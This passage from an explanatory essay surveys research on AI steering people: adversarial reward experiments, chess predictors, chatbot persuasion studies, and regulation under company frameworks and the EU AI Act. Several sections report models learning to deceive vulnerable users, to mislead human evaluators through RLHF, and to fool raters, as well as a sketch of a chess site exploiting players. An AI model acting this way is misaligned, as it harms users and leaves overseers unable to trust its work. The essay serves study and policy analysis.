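weight on equal shares = (units in the pool / 200)^22

A full pool gives a weight of 1, so everyone receives the same amount. With 190 units the weight is 0.32, and with 180 it is 0.10, so most of the units go to players who have been returning them. In one experiment the rule did about as well as the trained manager, and players preferred it. The researchers had used their imitation players to choose the exponent, but the finished rule doesn't contain them, so someone who saw only the formula couldn't tell that a human model had helped to produce it.

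### How far the results carry

None of these tasks resembles an important decision. People have no reason to prefer the left square to the right one beforehand, and giving someone a preference is probably much easier than reversing one. Raising how often people choose a square from 50% to 70% is weak evidence about whether a similar program could change a vote or a medical decision.

The stakes were also small. Participants in the competition received 40 cents plus a cent for each reward. Under RaCaS, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average. The others, who followed the pattern, found 24.6 and so earned about 3.4 cents less. People with more money at stake might have explored more.

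In the task with two squares, the adversary controlled all the evidence about which side was better. Hiding rewards would not have worked if people could see what they had missed, and outside the laboratory they can often compare experiences with others or find other evidence. The trivia experiment partly answers this objection, because the assistant controlled only its own answers and the students learned the truth after every question. They gave less weight to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but too slowly to prevent the damage.

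The participants also didn't know that anyone was trying to steer them. A warning might lead people to try the other side more often, which would expose the hidden rewards, but none of these studies tested a warning. Koster and colleagues did tell players that the manager wanted everyone to earn as much as possible. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings under the manager rose from the first game to the third. The steering didn't weaken even though players knew about it and had time to get used to it, but they had good reason to cooperate.

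Nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, seem to have much less effect in ordinary life than RaCaS had in the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correction for unpublished failures, whereas the effect of RaCaS was 1.16. They regard the RaCaS result as a lower limit on what such a program could achieve, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. That is plausible for the task they studied, but it gives no reason to expect a similar effect where people have other information and preferences of their own.

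### What a chess predictor would need

No one seems to have used a chess predictor to steer players in this way. The experiments suggest that someone would have to give the program a goal, control over something the player sees, and a way to learn which actions serve the goal, usually by practicing on a predictor.

Chess websites already control the puzzles, computer opponents and hints that players get. A site that wanted players to feel they need lessons could use Maia-3 to pick puzzles that people with their rating usually get wrong. If a player would fail 30% of ordinary puzzles and the site chooses ones with a 60% chance of failure, the expected number of failures in a set of 20 rises from 6 to 12. For such a simple goal, the site doesn't need a training loop, because it can sort the puzzles by predicted difficulty.

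Selling the lessons is harder because Maia predicts only the next move, not whether someone who has just failed 12 puzzles will buy a lesson, try again or leave. The site would need a second predictor, trained on records of what users did after winning and losing, and a program that tries different sequences of successes and failures on that predictor to find the most profitable one. The steering would depend mostly on the second predictor, which might need very little information about chess.

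A large site might not need either predictor. Dezfouli and colleagues ruled out training their adversary directly on people because it would have taken too long and required too many trials. A website with millions of users could run many of those trials as part of its normal business, by showing different users different puzzles and keeping the ones that sell the most lessons.

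## Persuasion by language models and the rules against manipulation

The programs in those laboratory experiments steered people mostly by timing rewards and images. A language model can give reasons, answer objections and make things up. Researchers have measured how well this persuades people in tens of thousands of conversations. Some have also separated the effect of what a chatbot knows about the listener from everything else that makes it convincing.

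### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model argued for a position the researchers assigned, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group, so an effect of 10 points could mean an average of 60 instead of 50.

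The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to estimate how much each contributed:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Choosing each reply with a predictor of belief change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing each reply with a predictor of belief change (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26, possibly chance |
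| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Model size mattered less than the further training developers did after the original training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from using 100 times the computing power of the largest models at the time.

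In this research, the model that predicts belief change is the closest counterpart to Maia. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would move. A language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most. A chess program that sets traps works the same way, predicting how a person will respond to each possible move and choosing the one with the best expected result.

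A simple formula shows what such a predictor can add. If the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve, then

expected gain = r × s × m

where r is the correlation between predicted and real persuasiveness, s is the standard deviation of real persuasiveness among the replies, and m depends on how many replies there are. For 12 replies m is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87. With r = 0.3 and s = 2 points, choosing among 12 replies adds about 1 point. If the replies differ only half as much, the gain is half as large. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the predictor helped commercial models less, since their replies may vary less.

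Predicting the listener's response brought a clear gain, but imitating persuasive conversations did not. A small open model's score rose from about 6 points to 9 when a predictor chose its replies, matching an older version of GPT-4o. The predictor was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model did not reach that score alone.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Techniques based on the psychology of persuasion were less effective, and two of them did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Those two were moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

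More claims also meant more false ones. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one under average conditions. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model that the researchers told to invent information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

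People exercise informed judgment when they change their minds after hearing true and relevant facts. Telling someone six or seven false claims in nine minutes is closer to manipulation, even if nobody chose the claims for their effect, because the listener has little chance to check them. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on people's views remained a month later.

### AI against expert persuaders

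Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues used a quiz in which either a language model or a person who earned more by succeeding argued for particular answers, some of them wrong. As the title indicates, the models could be more persuasive than the people.

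Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported a tougher comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). They recruited several kinds of human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
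|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

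The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words almost immediately. Held to about 51 words and 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations had as many turns as before, so the difference came from how much it could say in each turn.

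This suggests that the AI won mainly by delivering more information rather than by understanding its listeners better than the debaters did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a limit of 51 words also gives the AI less room to use whatever it understands about its listeners. Matching elite debaters at equal length still requires considerable general knowledge about what people find convincing.

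In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the setting favored persuasion because the researchers recruited people to hold these conversations. According to the 2025 study, few people may choose to spend that long discussing politics with a chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a system with harmful goals could use persuasion on its auditors. A move predictor can't make claims, so it has no comparable way to influence an auditor.

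### Does knowing the listener help?

Knowledge of people may seem to matter most in personalization, which means adapting a message to its recipient. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal details about them, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people moved toward their opponent's view were about 80% higher than with a human opponent. For example, if the probability were 33% with a human opponent, it would be 47% with GPT-4.

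Without the details, GPT-4's lead was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large in about 31% of such experiments. This doesn't show that the details helped GPT-4, because one lead can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't significant. Measuring the effect of the details requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with them and GPT-4 without them.

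Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 with far more people and found the gain of 0.43 points. One of their three methods gave the model the person's initial rating and the reasons for it, and the other two also used nine facts about the person's background and politics in training. No method added as much as 1 point.

Later results haven't settled the matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as divided.

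The conflict probably arises partly because researchers personalize messages in different ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that some studies use people's initial opinions and others use their demographics, and that richer information about personality or moral values might work better. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the best personalized approach can't be worse than the best generic one, because a system that knows the recipient can still send the generic message. The useful questions are which personalized approach works and how much it adds.

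That argument assumes that the system knows when its guess about the recipient is wrong. Suppose a message that fits adds 2 points to the generic effect, and one that doesn't fit subtracts 3. If q is the chance of a good fit, personalization pays only when

2q − 3(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 60%. Demographic facts are a weak guide to what will convince a particular person, so small average gains are about what one should expect.

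Chess shows a similar pattern. A personal model predicts a player's moves somewhat better than a model of everyone at that strength, but most of the accuracy comes from the general model. Banning chatbots from using personal data would leave most of their persuasive power intact.

A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If personalization moved 2% of listeners by 20 points and no one else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. They found no sign that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. One line of research gives a reason to worry about it.

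### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, as a company might with thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize them and treated the others normally.

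The models learned to target vulnerable people without being given a list of them or told to look for them. A model that treats everyone well gets normal ratings, but one that also flatters or deceives the few users who reward it gets slightly higher ratings, so training favors the second. To pick out those users, the model has to infer from a conversation what kind of person it is talking to. A general language model can already do much of this.

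Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an inspector who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The inspector would have to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognize what is wrong with it. Williams and Carroll tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

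The users in this study were simulated and the researchers chose the 2% figure, so it doesn't measure how many real people are vulnerable. But companies do use this kind of feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

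### Learning to fool the judge

The best-known early case comes from a method for training AI on human judgments, which Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the desired behavior. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

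The method relies on an approval model, usually called a reward model, which is a network that predicts the raters' choices. It gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A clip that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen by the rater. As Christiano and colleagues noted, this is the Elo formula apart from the scale, with clips in place of players and a rater's choice in place of a game's result. The robot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores.

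The robot's controller didn't need any information about people. The raters saw the scene from a single angle, so they couldn't tell a real grasp from an apparent one. The approval model learned to score both highly, and the robot learned to produce the apparent grasp, which was easier. Leela's handicap networks learned to exploit human errors in a similar way, by practicing against a program that had learned from people.

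Today's language models go through the same kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether it makes their mistakes harder to catch. Human evaluators had a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long text or computer programs it had written. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their incorrect work that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

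A second experiment helps to identify the cause. It replaced the approval model with a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The models' accuracy improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. Each kind of training improved the skill it rewarded, either giving correct answers or making answers seem correct.

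Strong optimization makes even a rare blind spot important. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a flaw that raters mistake for a strength, and the approval model gives these answers its highest scores. If the program produces one answer, it has a 5% chance of containing the flaw. If the program produces 12 and picks the highest-scoring one, the chance rises to 46%, and with 20 it reaches 64%.

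### A copied judge and a copied player

Developers train both approval models and move predictors to predict recorded human choices, including mistakes. If modeling humans meant only predicting their errors, both kinds of model would be equally suspect.

They differ in the role of the person they copy. An approval model copies the judge who is supposed to catch errors. If evaluators tend to miss a certain bug, the approval model scores programs with that bug too highly, training produces more of them, and the same evaluators then approve them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this loss of an independent audit.

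A move predictor such as Maia imitates the players whose games it was trained on, but nobody relies on those players to judge moves or results. However well Maia predicts their mistakes, Stockfish can still identify them, and the rules of chess still determine who has won.

Optimizing against a model of human chess moves therefore leads to different results than optimizing against a model of human approval. When Leela's handicap bots win by exploiting human mistakes, the checkmate is still real. A language model trained against an approval model is rewarded for the judge's approval, which it can get without doing the task. The people who would have to notice this are the same people whose approval it has learned to win.

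A move predictor could become dangerous in the same way if someone used it to choose chess advice that players would approve of. An approval model does less harm where an independent check exists, such as tests that a program must pass. A rule aimed at this danger would have to be based on how a system is used, because harmless and dangerous systems could have nearly identical networks.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

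Companies that build the most advanced models publish frameworks that describe the abilities they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September. The version in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

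Google defines the ability in this threshold by its effect on people, not by how well a system models them. A system could cross the threshold with only a crude model of human psychology, by overwhelming people with claims. Even an excellent model could leave a system below the threshold if the system had no way to use it.

Google's testing method fits this definition. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign the participants to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers then measure attitudes again, along with behavior. They record both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

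Maia would fall far below the threshold because it doesn't converse and chess is not a high-stakes context in the relevant sense. Google assesses only its most advanced general models, so it would have no reason to test a chess network.

Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. For models that reach it, the framework recommends relatively modest protection against theft, on the grounds that harm from manipulation develops slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. That reasoning fits mass propaganda better than it fits a model misleading its own auditors, because the model would be targeting only a handful of people and the wider public may not have time to notice.

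### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, and recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

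OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but doesn't say which ones it fails. Measuring the ability is probably not the main obstacle, since Hackenburg and colleagues have done it in great detail. It is much harder to show how a 10-point shift in opinion could lead to thousands of deaths, and people can often correct a false belief before it does much damage.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly through rules on how people use its products. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Someone would break these rules with a chess predictor only by using it for political purposes.

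The same framework includes a research category called "Undermining Safeguards," which covers a model's ability and tendency to deceive the people overseeing it. Such deception is closer to the danger that worries Kumar and Garrabrant than persuading voters is. Because this category also concerns abilities and tendencies, what Maia has learned about human error would not count against it.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior," including election interference and other organized campaigns.

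This document sets out three levels of ability for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand, because much of the harm comes from how people use a model. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, which leave traces across many accounts. But it offers little protection against a model that has learned to mislead its raters in training, because the raters have already approved the model by the time the company releases it.

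### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules are law, and breaking them can be expensive. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits, among other things, using AI to deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques or to exploit people's vulnerabilities.

*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the first ban applies only when several conditions all hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

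The law therefore applies to a technique together with its effect. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a company can break the rule without intending to cause significant harm, and the harm can build up over time. Under the same recital, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Most cases in this debate would fall outside the first ban. A chess trap is deceptive in a loose sense, and it leads an opponent to a move they would otherwise avoid, but losing a game is not significant harm. The hidden rewards in the task with two squares impaired people's judgment more seriously, but cost them only a few cents. A chatbot that used false claims to sell someone a ruinous investment would be a much clearer violation, even if it had no prior information about the buyer.

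The second ban is closer to the idea of exploiting weakness. It covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it too applies only where the distortion causes or is likely to cause significant harm. These categories don't include a tendency to overlook backward bishop moves or, in general, being easily flattered, so some of the users whom Williams and Carroll's models learned to target might have to rely on the first ban.

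The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) apply the bans to general-purpose and specialized systems, and to systems that companies build into other products. The Commission expects chatbot providers to take precautions before release against manipulation that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and partly for that reason the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

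The EU amended Article 5 in 2026. The changes entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the additions concern apps that create fake nude images and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The two earlier bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, remain.

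Other parts of Article 5 restrict what an AI system may infer about people. One prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Another prohibits inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply whether or not anyone uses the inferences to manipulate people, but they cover only particular subjects and settings, and predicting chess moves is not among them.

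A chess product could still break the law. Suppose a site for children used Maia to sell lessons by choosing puzzles that each child would probably fail. The children's age could bring the site under the second ban if the spending or distress amounted to significant harm. The ban would apply equally if the site had no move predictor and chose puzzles that most children had failed before.
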